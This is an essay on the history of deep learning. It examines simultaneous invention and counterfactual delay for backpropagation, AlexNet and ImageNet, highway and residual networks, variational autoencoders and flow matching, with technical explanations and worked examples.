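Paul Werbos dates his version of the calculation to about 1971, according to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, a history based largely on interviews. His 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard applied it to a model of nationalism, and a 1982 paper extended it to neural networks. Werbos knew of related work in control theory. Larry Ho, whom some later credited alongside Bryson with inventing backpropagation, sat on Werbos's thesis committee and doubted that his idea would work.

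David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, found the method again in 1982. He began with the delta rule, an existing way to adjust the weights of a network without hidden units, and looked for a version that worked with hidden units. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton told Radical Blog that he had encouraged Rumelhart to express it as gradient descent. With Ronald Williams, they wrote a report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), and then the paper that made the method famous, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). Both acknowledge that David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France had independently developed similar methods, though the 1985 report calls LeCun's only "roughly similar".

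| Inventor | Date | Same calculation? | Used for neural networks? | Knew of earlier versions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley and Bryson | 1960–61 | Yes, for steps in time | No | Earliest listed here |
| Linnainmaa | 1970 | Yes, in general form | No | No sign of it |
| Werbos | 1974, 1982 | Yes, though critics dispute the 1974 version | Yes, in 1982 | Yes, from control theory |
| Parker | 1985 | Very similar | Yes | Apparently not |
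| LeCun | 1985 | Roughly similar | Yes | Apparently not |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | 1985–86 | Yes | Yes | Not when Rumelhart found it in 1982 |

Backpropagation can be counted as one multiple discovery or two, depending on how it is described. Many people independently invented it as a way to calculate derivatives over nearly 30 years, while Werbos, Parker, LeCun and Rumelhart's group each invented it as a way to train hidden units. These four probably worked independently. However, Werbos recalled a stranger at a party who had heard of a method called "continuous feedback" that gave all the derivatives in a single pass, so the idea may have spread by word of mouth. Rumelhart said that he had known nothing of Werbos's work.

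The dates are also evidence against a constant yearly discovery rate. Neural network researchers in the 1960s badly wanted a way to train hidden units but did not find one. Werbos had one by about 1971, and three more groups found similar methods between 1982 and 1985.

### Why the idea found so few takers

Early researchers came close to backpropagation. Frank Rosenblatt, who built the perceptron learning machine in the late 1950s, wrote in 1962 of "back-propagating" errors to hidden units, but he used improvised rules instead of derivatives. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff trained single units by gradient descent, then tried for years to train two layers and failed because they kept the abrupt threshold. Widrow later said they would have given their eye teeth for something like backpropagation.

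Part of the obstacle was the belief that a neuron either fires or does not, which engineers had copied from biologists. Werbos took his smooth units to Marvin Minsky, an influential critic of perceptrons, and argued that neurons fire in volleys whose strength varies continuously. By Werbos's account, Minsky replied that nobody would believe two outsiders who contradicted the biologists. Werbos's thesis committee first asked for proofs, then called the idea too trivial for a Harvard doctorate after he had simplified it. In 1975 he gave the finished thesis to Laveen Kanal, a specialist in pattern recognition, but it got buried under other papers on Kanal's desk.

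Even the people who later popularized backpropagation set it aside at first. When Rumelhart explained it in 1982, Hinton objected that it would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights that no small change can improve even though much better settings exist. Hinton preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network with random units that he was developing with Terrence Sejnowski. In 1983 Rumelhart took slides on backpropagation and another subject to a meeting, and chose to present the other subject. Sejnowski tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster than the Boltzmann machine, but Hinton returned to it only after spending more than a year trying to make his own method work. When he asked his research group for a volunteer to program it, everyone refused, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend. He nearly gave up again because the hidden units did not show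 the pattern he expected, but then he checked the error and found that it was zero.

This history, most of which Liu takes from the participants' own recollections, weakens the simplest form of the argument from simultaneous invention. Several capable people knew of the method, yet for years almost nobody thought it worth testing. A count of inventors measures how easy an idea is to have, and in this case having the idea was easier than recognizing that it was worth testing.

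### What the 1986 paper added

Rumelhart and colleagues named two contributions in their 1985 report. The theoretical one was an efficient way to calculate the derivatives, which others already had. The experimental one was evidence that local minima were rarely a problem in practice. They trained networks hundreds of times on exclusive-or, a task that requires hidden units, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Only two runs got stuck in a local minimum.

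The *Nature* paper went further by showing what hidden units learn. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two families with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Each fact linked two people by a relationship such as "aunt". The network had a separate input unit for each of the 24 people, so nothing in the input indicated who was related to whom. After training, the network also completed the remaining four facts correctly. One hidden unit had learned to distinguish the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

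These results answered the objection that had stopped Hinton, and they gave psychologists and computer scientists a reason to care about backpropagation, a technique for calculating derivatives. Sejnowski soon used it to train NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text and appeared on prime-time television.

### Whether the computers of the 1970s were fast enough

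Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author, wrote in 1988 that researchers could easily have run these demonstrations in 1970. His claim can be checked from the published details. The family network had 576 weights and 54 adjustable thresholds, and it went through 100 facts 1,500 times. At about six arithmetic operations per weight or threshold for each fact, training would have taken roughly 570 million operations. A large scientific computer of the 1960s, such as the IBM 7094 that Linnainmaa's university used for heavy jobs, could do about 100,000 operations a second, so it would have needed around an hour and a half. A smaller task in the same paper, recognising symmetrical patterns, would have taken under two minutes.

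The computers were fast enough for the experiments but expensive to use. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a deep-learning researcher who has written several histories of the field, says on Serious Science that a dollar bought 10,000 times as much computing speed in the 1980s as in the 1960s. Showing that local minima were rare required hundreds of runs, which few researchers could have paid for in 1970. When asked about Werbos's idea years later, Minsky said he had thought it impractical because of both cost and local minima.

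Backpropagation was of some use even in the 1970s, when Werbos put it into a statistics package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that people could use to fit models to data. Someone with a computing budget who believed in the method could probably have demonstrated it convincingly with neural networks by the middle of the decade. Large practical gains needed far more computing power and came decades later, with networks trained on graphics processors.

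### The dispute over credit

The 1986 paper has four references, one to LeCun and none to Werbos, Linnainmaa or control theory. Schmidhuber has campaigned for years to correct such omissions. In *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), he traces the method from Kelley and Bryson onwards and says that the 1986 paper popularised it. He complains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that a review by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton cites their own work on backpropagation but leaves out its inventors. He credits Linnainmaa with the modern method and Werbos with its first application to neural networks in 1982, and says that Werbos's 1974 thesis lacked Linnainmaa's efficient form. Schmidhuber also argues that the field owes much to his own group, and he acknowledges that this can look like a conflict of interest.

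The participants disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. In a reply to Schmidhuber, Hinton said it was "completely wrong" to say that he had invented backpropagation (Synced, 2020). Rumelhart accepted that others had discovered it earlier but said that nobody had done much with those discoveries. Liu distinguishes priority from "paternity", meaning influence on later work, and credits Linnainmaa with only priority, Rumelhart with only paternity and Werbos with both. Priority is the right basis for a citation, but influence matters more when asking what would have happened without someone. Without Linnainmaa, almost nothing in neural network research would have changed, although he had the method 16 years before the *Nature* paper.

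### The delay without the 1986 authors

If Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had worked on something else, backpropagation would have been invented no later, because Werbos had already published it in 1982. For many people to adopt it, somebody would still have had to run persuasive experiments and publish them where many people would see them. Rumelhart's group took about three years to get from his rediscovery to the experiments of 1985. If Parker or LeCun had needed three years from their own 1985 publications, the demonstration would have come in 1988, two years later than it did.

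Uptake could have been quicker, since interest in neural networks was already reviving and two other people had the method. But Werbos's 1982 paper had attracted little notice by 1986, and another four years of neglect would have delayed uptake until 1990. By 1989, however, LeCun and his colleagues had a network that read handwritten postcodes, which would have been hard to ignore, although LeCun had worked with Hinton by then. A delay of one to four years therefore seems reasonable, with two years the most likely.

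That range assumes the three men would still have been active in the field. Hinton's Boltzmann machine and the books Rumelhart edited with James McClelland helped create the audience for backpropagation. If that work had also been missing, Parker and LeCun would have faced something closer to the indifference Werbos met, and a delay of five years or more would be plausible.

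## Image recognition networks, 2010 to 2015

Neural networks were still poor at recognising objects in ordinary photographs 25 years after the 1986 papers on backpropagation. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network that changed this, now called AlexNet. The network won a public contest in 2012 by so wide a margin that most computer vision researchers switched to deep learning within a year or two. A Swiss group had trained similar networks on the same kind of chip by 2011, but only on narrower tasks.

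### Convolutional networks and graphics processors

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across a picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the results. A filter that responds to vertical edges produces a map of where those edges are. The next layer slides its own filters over these maps and can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners. Between some layers, max-pooling shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The last few layers combine the resulting maps into a score for each category, and backpropagation adjusts all the weights.

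A network needs far fewer weights if it uses the same filters across the whole image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights in total. A separate weight between every input value and every unit in that layer would take about 44 billion. The computer still has to apply each of the 96 filters at 3,025 positions, but none of these calculations depends on another, so they can all run at the same time.

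A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip for drawing video games, suits this work because it has hundreds of small processors that run in parallel. In *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues reported that their GPU program was 10 to 60 times faster than a well-optimised program on an ordinary processor. For one large network, a single pass through the training images took 35 minutes instead of more than 35 hours.

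### From the first GPU networks to AlexNet

At least six groups ran neural networks on GPUs before 2011. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Schmidhuber's survey of the field, lists Oh and Jung in 2004, Chellapilla and colleagues in 2006 and Raina and colleagues in 2009. Chellapilla's group was the first to use a convolutional network. Two more groups built convolutional networks on GPUs in 2009 and 2010, but most of this early code was too rigid for trying out different designs, as Raschka explains in *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* In 2009, Hinton's group in Toronto trained a speech recognition network on GPUs using CUDA, software Nvidia had announced in 2006 for running calculations other than graphics on its graphics chips.

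The Swiss group worked at IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, where Dan Cireşan wrote flexible GPU code with Schmidhuber and others. According to SwissCognitive's *Interview with Jurgen Schmidhuber* (2021), their network won a Chinese handwriting contest in May 2011, a traffic sign contest that August, and two more contests in 2012. On traffic signs it had an error rate of 0.56 per cent, about half that of human test subjects. The closest neural network competitor, from Yann LeCun's group, made three times as many errors, and the best method without a neural network made six times as many.

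The Swiss networks could also handle large collections of images. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012) trained one on 938,679 handwritten Chinese characters in 3,755 categories. AlexNet's contest supplied about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. But the character images were much smaller, at 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers each, compared with the 150,528 numbers AlexNet took in for each photograph.

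That contest was the ImageNet challenge, which used photographs from a much larger collection. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. AlexNet's error was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues achieved this by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which they had first trained on the larger collection, but even a single network had an error of 18.2 per cent. The runner-up combined several classifiers that relied on hand-designed image features. Oxford's baseline entry, which used the same type of features, had an error of 27.3 per cent in ImageNet's official results.

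### What the Toronto group knew

Krizhevsky and colleagues knew of the Swiss work. They cite two of the Swiss group's papers, from 2011 and 2012, and describe their own design as "somewhat similar" to one of its networks. AlexNet therefore can't count as an independent discovery of how to train a deep convolutional network on GPUs. Still, the Toronto group was already working toward such a network. It had speech results from 2009, and Krizhevsky had written an unpublished paper in 2010 about convolutional networks for small photographs. The citations don't show whether the Swiss contest wins encouraged the Toronto group to attempt something larger.

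The Toronto group also made its own improvements, of which it considered the rectified linear unit the most important. This unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. The Swiss networks used an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, which slows learning. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, a network with rectified units reached a given training error six times faster than one with an S-shaped curve. The group also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one unit.

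Results on CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison of the two groups in 2012. Cireşan and colleagues reported about 16 per cent error for a typical single network in their better set-up and 11.2 per cent for eight networks together. A single Toronto network reached 11 per cent. The Swiss group was thus somewhat behind on natural photographs, but probably by less than the gap between AlexNet and the ImageNet runner-up. If the sixfold difference in speed carried over to ImageNet, training a network of AlexNet's size with the older curve would have been possible, but would have taken about a month instead of five or six days.

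### ImageNet was scarcer than the method

By 2012 several groups could train large convolutional networks, but only one had built a dataset like ImageNet. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, started ImageNet in 2007. Her previous dataset had 9,000 images in 101 categories, and she wanted the new one to cover every common kind of object. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Many colleagues doubted that existing algorithms would benefit from so much data.

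Li first planned to pay students to choose and label the pictures, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut that to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final collection, and the cost nearly exhausted her laboratory's funds. When she presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it only a poster presentation. She then turned part of it into an annual contest to attract attention. Eleven teams took part in 2010, fewer entered in 2011, and the winning scores in both years were only slightly better than earlier results. Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

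ImageNet looks like a singleton. The nearest alternative that Krizhevsky and colleagues mention is LabelMe, which had hundreds of thousands of images. They found that even 1.2 million images were too few to train their network without special measures against overfitting, in which a network memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns. In a later reprint of the paper, they called Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had already written in 2011 that their networks seemed to be the best image recognisers available, provided there was a large enough labelled dataset.

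Counting the people who worked on neural networks would not have revealed how scarce this ingredient was, because Li was hardly thinking about neural networks. Her project was the kind of idea that worries Clancy, one whose importance most people see only afterwards. But it had only recently become possible, because it depended on Google's image search and on Mechanical Turk, which Amazon had launched only a couple of years before she began. The fact that she finished first, by 2009, is therefore weaker evidence that the idea was rare than it would be if others had ignored the same opportunity for decades.

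The contest mattered as well as the data. The organisers kept the correct answers for the 2012 test images private, and every team faced the same test, so nobody could easily dismiss AlexNet's margin. The Swiss wins had been just as clear, but in narrower fields such as traffic signs and handwriting. Around that time a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers in the field assumed that learning from examples alone would never work for objects in natural photographs, and success on ImageNet could refute that assumption in a way the Swiss wins could not.

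ImageNet was open to any research group from 2010, but Understanding AI reports that Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network. At least one other large project was training on the collection by 2012. LibreTexts' *Recent progress in image recognition* describes a network from Stanford and Google that used 16 million of its images in about 20,000 categories. That project relied heavily on unsupervised learning, in which a network learns patterns from unlabeled pictures, and its design differed from AlexNet's in many details. But its team had the data, the computers and enough confidence in neural networks to be a plausible second source of the breakthrough.

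### Did hardware prices set the date?

Some writers think that the price of computing determines when AI advances happen, and that the people involved matter much less. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites decades-old forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and others, based on trends in computing power. They expected computing to become cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first systems somewhat below human level in the 2020s. One version of the argument adds that few people believed in neural networks, so nobody would spend much on testing them. On this view, the decisive experiment had to wait until a researcher could afford it without having to persuade anyone.

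AlexNet's hardware seems at first to fit this account well. Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which had sold new for about $500 each, or $1,000 in total. Finding a good design, however, took many training runs.

However, price doesn't explain the exact year. The Swiss group already had two GTX 580 cards and two slightly older ones in 2011, when ImageNet was also available. Even half of AlexNet's hardware would have been enough for a striking result. A version of AlexNet trained on one card, with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, had a top-5 error of about 18.2 per cent on the data from the 2010 contest, compared with 25.7 per cent for the best published result from any other method.

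A laboratory willing to spend $10,000 could also have acted earlier. If the cost of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a budget ten times as large brings an experiment forward by more than six years. For AlexNet, that would have been about 2006, when CUDA was only just appearing and ImageNet didn't exist. Falling prices explain why several groups turned to GPUs in the same decade. But by 2010 the chips were affordable, and the remaining delay came about because too few people thought the experiment was worth running.

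The dataset probably cost far more than the two cards. Collecting three judgements on each of 14 million images takes 42 million judgements. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per judgement, the labelling alone would have cost $42,000, or 42 times as much as the cards. A forecast based only on the price of computing would leave out the cost of labelling.

### Highway and residual networks

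After AlexNet, researchers improved their ImageNet scores partly by adding layers. AlexNet had eight, and the best networks of 2014 had around twenty. Beyond that point, more layers often made a network worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that an ordinary 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one even on the training images, which ruled out overfitting as the cause. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra ones pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find such a solution.

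Two groups published remedies in 2015. In May, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, proposed a new kind of layer. An ordinary layer takes in a list of numbers x and puts out y = H(x), where H stands for the usual weights and non-linear function. A highway layer computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · C(x)

Here T is the transform gate, which controls how much of the new result goes into the output, and C is the carry gate, which controls how much of the original input does. The layer learns how to set its gates. To keep things simple, Srivastava and colleagues made the two gates add up to one, so that C = 1 − T:

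y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

In December, He and colleagues at Microsoft Research published the residual layer:

y = F(x) + x

F is the correction, or residual, that the layer adds to its input x. If the best output is x unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards zero.

The residual layer is the general highway layer with both gates fixed open. Setting T = 1 and C = 1 in the first equation gives y = H(x) + x, which is the residual equation with H in place of F. The version that Srivastava and colleagues tested can't do this, because opening its transform gate fully closes its carry gate. But it can be rewritten as

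y = x + T(x) · (H(x) − x)

so it too adds a correction to the input, and the transform gate sets the size of the correction.

The difference can matter in a very deep network. If every carry gate were 0.95, the part of the input carried directly through 100 layers would shrink to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent of its original size. In a residual network, it would not shrink. The example exaggerates the weakness of highway networks, because they can learn to open their carry gates further and information also travels through H.

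### Whether they were the same invention

Both groups had found that a direct path around each layer or group of layers makes deep networks trainable. Described this way, their inventions were the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained highway networks of up to 100 layers to recognise handwritten digits, while ordinary networks became much harder to train as they grew deeper. *Training Very Deep Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015), a fuller paper, followed in July.

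Described more narrowly, highway networks and residual networks are different inventions. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that the direct path in a residual network has no weights of its own and never closes, and that highway networks had not shown better accuracy at depths above 100 layers. Their 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.0 per cent on its single best guess, against 28.5 per cent for the same network without direct paths. They also trained networks of 152 layers, and a combination of their networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent. The highway paper had already shown that deep networks could learn. The residual paper's evidence that extra depth improved accuracy was more useful to anyone choosing a design.

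The seven months between the two papers don't measure how long a second inventor would have taken to appear. Kaiming He and colleagues call highway networks "concurrent" with their own work. But they also cite the May paper as one of two that had reported the problem with deeper networks, so they had read it before they published. Neither paper records when the Microsoft group started, so the residual layer may have been a parallel idea, a simplification of the highway layer, or some of each.

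He's group also influenced Srivastava and colleagues, who set their initial weights with a method that He's group had published that February. Srivastava and colleagues took their gates from long short-term memory, an older network design by Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber that uses gates to preserve information over many steps. He and colleagues instead discuss earlier shortcut connections and methods from image retrieval and numerical analysis. Both groups had the same reason to work on deeper networks, because the 2014 results had just shown that these recognised images better.

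### How long each advance would have waited

If the Toronto group had not entered the ImageNet contest, a similar result would probably have come six months to three years later. The most likely delay is about one year, because the next contest was in 2013 and the Swiss, LeCun's group and the Stanford and Google team all had much of what they needed. The delay could have reached three years if all three had kept working on other problems while interest in the contest faded.

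Without Li, a comparable dataset might have appeared two to five years later. Her own team needed two years even with Mechanical Turk, and no rival is known to have started. The upper figure is a guess at how long someone else would have taken to accept the cost and the doubts of colleagues. Deep learning as a whole would probably have been delayed less, because it was already succeeding in speech recognition, and progress there would have made the need for more labelled images easier to see.

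Without the Microsoft group, residual networks would probably have arrived six months to two years later. Highway networks were already public, so someone only had to remove the gates and test the result at full scale. The full-scale test needed a well-equipped laboratory, whereas Srivastava and colleagues had developed highway networks on GPUs that Nvidia donated. Without the highway group, residual networks would have arrived between zero and about one year later, depending on how much the Microsoft group took from the May paper. Without either group, a delay of one to three years seems reasonable, because anyone who tried to build a deeper network would have run into the same problem.

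## Image generators: variational autoencoders and flow matching

An image generator learns from a collection of pictures and then makes new ones of the same kind. It usually uses a neural network to turn random numbers, called noise, into an image. Two methods of training such networks are among the clearest cases of simultaneous invention in deep learning. Two groups published the variational autoencoder in December 2013 and January 2014, and three groups published flow matching in September and October 2022.

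### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z, called a code, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the image from the code. For each number in the code, the encoder gives an average μ and a spread σ, and the computer draws the number at random from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with that average and spread. Training also pulls these curves towards a standard one with average 0 and spread 1. After training, anyone can make a new image by drawing each number in a code from the standard curve and decoding the result.

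For each training image, the aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of log p(x|z) − KL

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curves are from the standard one. For each number in the code, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The random draw is an obstacle to training. Backpropagation needs to know how z changes when μ or σ changes slightly, and a random draw has no such derivative. Both groups solved this by drawing the randomness separately:

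z = μ + σ × ε

The noise ε comes from the standard bell curve and doesn't depend on the network. Once ε is fixed, z changes as fast as μ and ε times as fast as σ.

Suppose μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, so z = μ + σε = 1.2, and let the error be z². The error changes 2.4 times as fast as z, so its derivative is 2.4 for μ and 2.4 × 0.4 = 0.96 for σ. Over many draws of ε, these derivatives average 2 and 1, the exact derivatives of the average error μ² + σ². An older estimator multiplies the error by the rate at which the log-probability of the drawn z changes with μ. It has the same average, but in this example its variance is about 22 times as large, so training would need far more draws.

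### Two routes to the same device

In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) proved that the substitution leaves the average unchanged and listed many non-Gaussian distributions for which it also works. They tested small networks on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. Their method learned faster and reached a better result than the wake-sleep algorithm, a 1995 method that also trains an encoder and a decoder. Training on a million examples took 20 to 40 minutes on an ordinary processor.

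Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, started from two older theorems, published by Robert Price in 1958 and Georges Bonnet in 1964, on how the average of a function over a Gaussian changes with the Gaussian's centre and width. They then derived the substitution as an alternative that needs less computation, in a form that allows the numbers in a code to be correlated. They also showed that the variance of their estimate stays bounded as the code gets longer, whereas that of the older estimator grows in proportion to the code's length.

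Their models could have several layers of random variables, and they tested these models on five image collections. In one test, the model filled in photographs of house numbers that were missing up to 80 per cent of their pixels. On handwritten digits, where a lower score is better, it scored 86.6, compared with 91.3 for wake-sleep and about 84.6 for the best existing model.

Despite these differences, the two groups made the same invention. Both trained an encoder and a decoder together, maximised the same quantity and used the same substitution to get gradients through the random draw.

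There is also good evidence that the two groups worked independently. Kingma and Welling revised their paper to cite the one by Rezende and colleagues, which they say was "developed independently of ours". Rezende and colleagues say that the two approaches "were developed simultaneously". Each group gave up a claim to sole credit by saying this, so their accounts deserve less caution than participants' accounts of priority often do. The derivations also differ, and a group that had copied the substitution would have had little reason to reach it through theorems from 1958 and 1964.

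The groups knew something of each other's work. Kingma and Welling cite a 2013 paper about a related model, which Daan Wierstra wrote with two other colleagues. That model's codes were made of zeros and ones, so it didn't use the Gaussian substitution, but the paper may have drawn attention to the same problem.

Without Kingma and Welling, the method would have appeared at most two months later. Without Rezende and colleagues as well, a delay of six months to two years seems a reasonable guess. Kingma and Welling note that Tim Salimans and David Knowles had used a similar substitution in a different algorithm in 2013. Rezende and colleagues report that Alex Graves had applied the Gaussian theorems to large neural networks in 2011.

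### How flow matching works

Flow matching trains a network to move noise gradually towards data. Time t runs from 0, when there is only noise, to 1, when there is a finished image. At each moment the network gives a velocity v(x, t), and the computer moves x accordingly:

dx/dt = v(x, t)

To train the network, the computer picks a noise sample x₀, a real image x₁ and a random time t, and mixes the two:

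x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

As t increases, this point travels in a straight line from x₀ to x₁. Differentiating with respect to t gives its velocity:

dx_t/dt = x₁ − x₀

The network sees only x_t and t, and has to predict x₁ − x₀. Training minimises the average squared error:

average of ‖v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

An image is a long list of numbers, but one number is enough for an example. If x₀ = −1, x₁ = 3 and t = 0.25, then x_t = 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0, and the network should predict 3 − (−1) = 4.

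Other pairs can pass through the same point at the same time. The pair x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 0 is also at 0 when t = 0.25, but its velocity is 0. If the two pairs are equally common and no others pass through, the network's best prediction is their average, 2. That gives an average squared error of 4, whereas predicting 4 every time would give 8. In general, if Y is the correct velocity for a randomly chosen pair at this point, then

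average of (v − Y)² = (v − average of Y)² + variance of Y

The last term doesn't depend on v, so training pushes v towards the average velocity.

The average is enough because the aim is to get the right mixture of images, and it doesn't matter which noise sample becomes which image. Similarly, the number of cars on a stretch of road depends on how many enter and leave, not on where each driver is going. If points move at the average velocity everywhere, as many enter each region, and as many leave it, as under the original straight lines, so the points have the right distribution at every moment, including the end.

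To make an image, the computer starts with new noise and follows the velocities in small steps. In the example, a step of 0.05 from x = 0 would move the point to 0 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

### Three versions of one method

*Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) used exactly this straight line. *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022) allowed any smooth path between the two ends and used a curved one in most of its experiments. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) started with a cloud of noise that shrinks towards each image. Its straight-line version leaves a small amount of noise, s, at the end. The table applies each formula to x₀ = −1 and x₁ = 3 at t = 0.25, with s = 0.01.

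| | Liu and colleagues | Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden | Lipman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ | cos(πt/2)x₀ + sin(πt/2)x₁ | (1 − (1 − s)t)x₀ + t x₁ |
| Position | 0 | 0.22 | −0.0025 |
| Velocity to predict | 4 | 4.95 | 3.99 |
| Starting point | Noise or other data | Noise or other data | Gaussian noise |

The groups developed the idea in different directions. Liu and colleagues wanted to generate images in very few steps. They trained a second network on pairs of noise samples and the images that the first network had made from them, which straightens the paths from noise to image. They tested both networks on small colour photographs and measured quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images statistically with real ones. Lower scores are better. With a single step, the first network scored 378, too poor to be useful, and the second scored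 12.2. Training the second network further for one-step use lowered its score to 4.85.

Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden gave more attention to guarantees. They proved that the generated distribution stays close to the real one if the error in the velocities is small enough. They also pointed out that the squared error stays above zero even for a perfect network, as it does in the example, so researchers can't use it to tell when training has succeeded. Their version of the objective provides a partial check.

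Lipman and colleagues ran the largest comparison with diffusion models, the leading image generators of the time, which learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to images. Using the same network on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, straight-line flow matching scored 14.5 (lower is better) and ran the network 138 times per image, compared with 17.4 and 264 runs for a standard diffusion method.

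Despite their differences, these are the same invention in a stricter sense than highway and residual networks are. Each group chose a path between noise and data in advance and trained a network by least squares to predict the velocity along it. Liu and colleagues also described a general version that allows any smooth path, including the curve in the table.

Liu and colleagues cited neither of the other papers in their first version. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden call the other two "co-incident works", and Lipman and colleagues write that the others reached similar objectives "concurrently". Earlier work by both groups supports these statements. Vanden-Eijnden published work in 2010 on transforming one distribution into another. Lipman had co-written two earlier papers on training flows without simulating them, but one method required integrals that were hard to estimate and the other had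 biased gradients. Someone who read Liu's paper in September could have copied the formula by October, but would have had little time to add the theorems and the ImageNet experiments.

If any one of these groups had been absent, flow matching would have arrived at most two months later. If all three had been absent, it would probably still have arrived within about a year. Lipman and colleagues name another team, led by Kirill Neklyudov, that derived a related objective under a narrower assumption.

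### Why shared sources lead to close dates

All three groups cite the same few earlier papers. In 2018 Ricky Chen, later one of Lipman's co-authors, and his colleagues showed how to use a neural network as a velocity field. But training it meant simulating the whole path from noise to data at every training step, which was too slow for large images. In 2020 Jonathan Ho and colleagues made excellent images with a diffusion model trained by simple regression. Later that year, Yang Song and colleagues showed that every diffusion model has a matching flow without randomness. An obvious next question was whether one could train the flow directly, with the same kind of regression but without the diffusion.

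All three groups also cite a less famous 2021 paper by Stefano Peluchetti, and Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that their first theorem can be derived from a result in that paper.

A shared source can produce close dates even if the discovery was not about to happen without it. Suppose three groups each need 20 to 24 months to turn a new result into a paper of their own. They will publish within four months of one another. If the source had appeared five years later, all three papers would have come about five years later, still within four months of one another. The gap between the papers depends on how similar the groups' working times were, so we can't use it to estimate how long the world would have waited without the source.

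The flow-matching dates fit this pattern. Song and colleagues released their paper in November 2020, and the first of the three flow-matching papers came 22 months later. If independent discoveries had arrived at random, one every 22 months on average, the chance of two more within two months of the first would have been about 0.4 per cent. That average is a guess based on a single gap, and people notice simultaneous discoveries because their dates are close, but the clustering still suggests a common cause.

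Two other causes were likely besides the shared papers. Diffusion models had produced striking pictures from written descriptions by 2022, which gave many researchers a reason to look for faster versions. Liu and colleagues, Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, and Lipman and colleagues also faced the same deadline, because they all published at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, which accepts submissions once a year. A deadline can bring forward a paper that would otherwise have come out months later, making the publication dates closer together than the discoveries were.

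The variational autoencoder has a similar background. Both groups cite a 2012 paper by David Blei, Michael Jordan and John Paisley on reducing the variance of the older gradient estimator, and then-recent work on fitting probability models to large datasets. Both also cite Rajesh Ranganath, Sean Gerrish and Blei, who proposed a different solution to the same problem at about the same time. But the Gaussian theorems were about 50 years old, and Rezende and colleagues remark that few people seemed to use them. So the chance of discovery was probably low for decades and rose quickly once researchers wanted to train large probability models with neural networks.

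### Current uses and relevance to AGI

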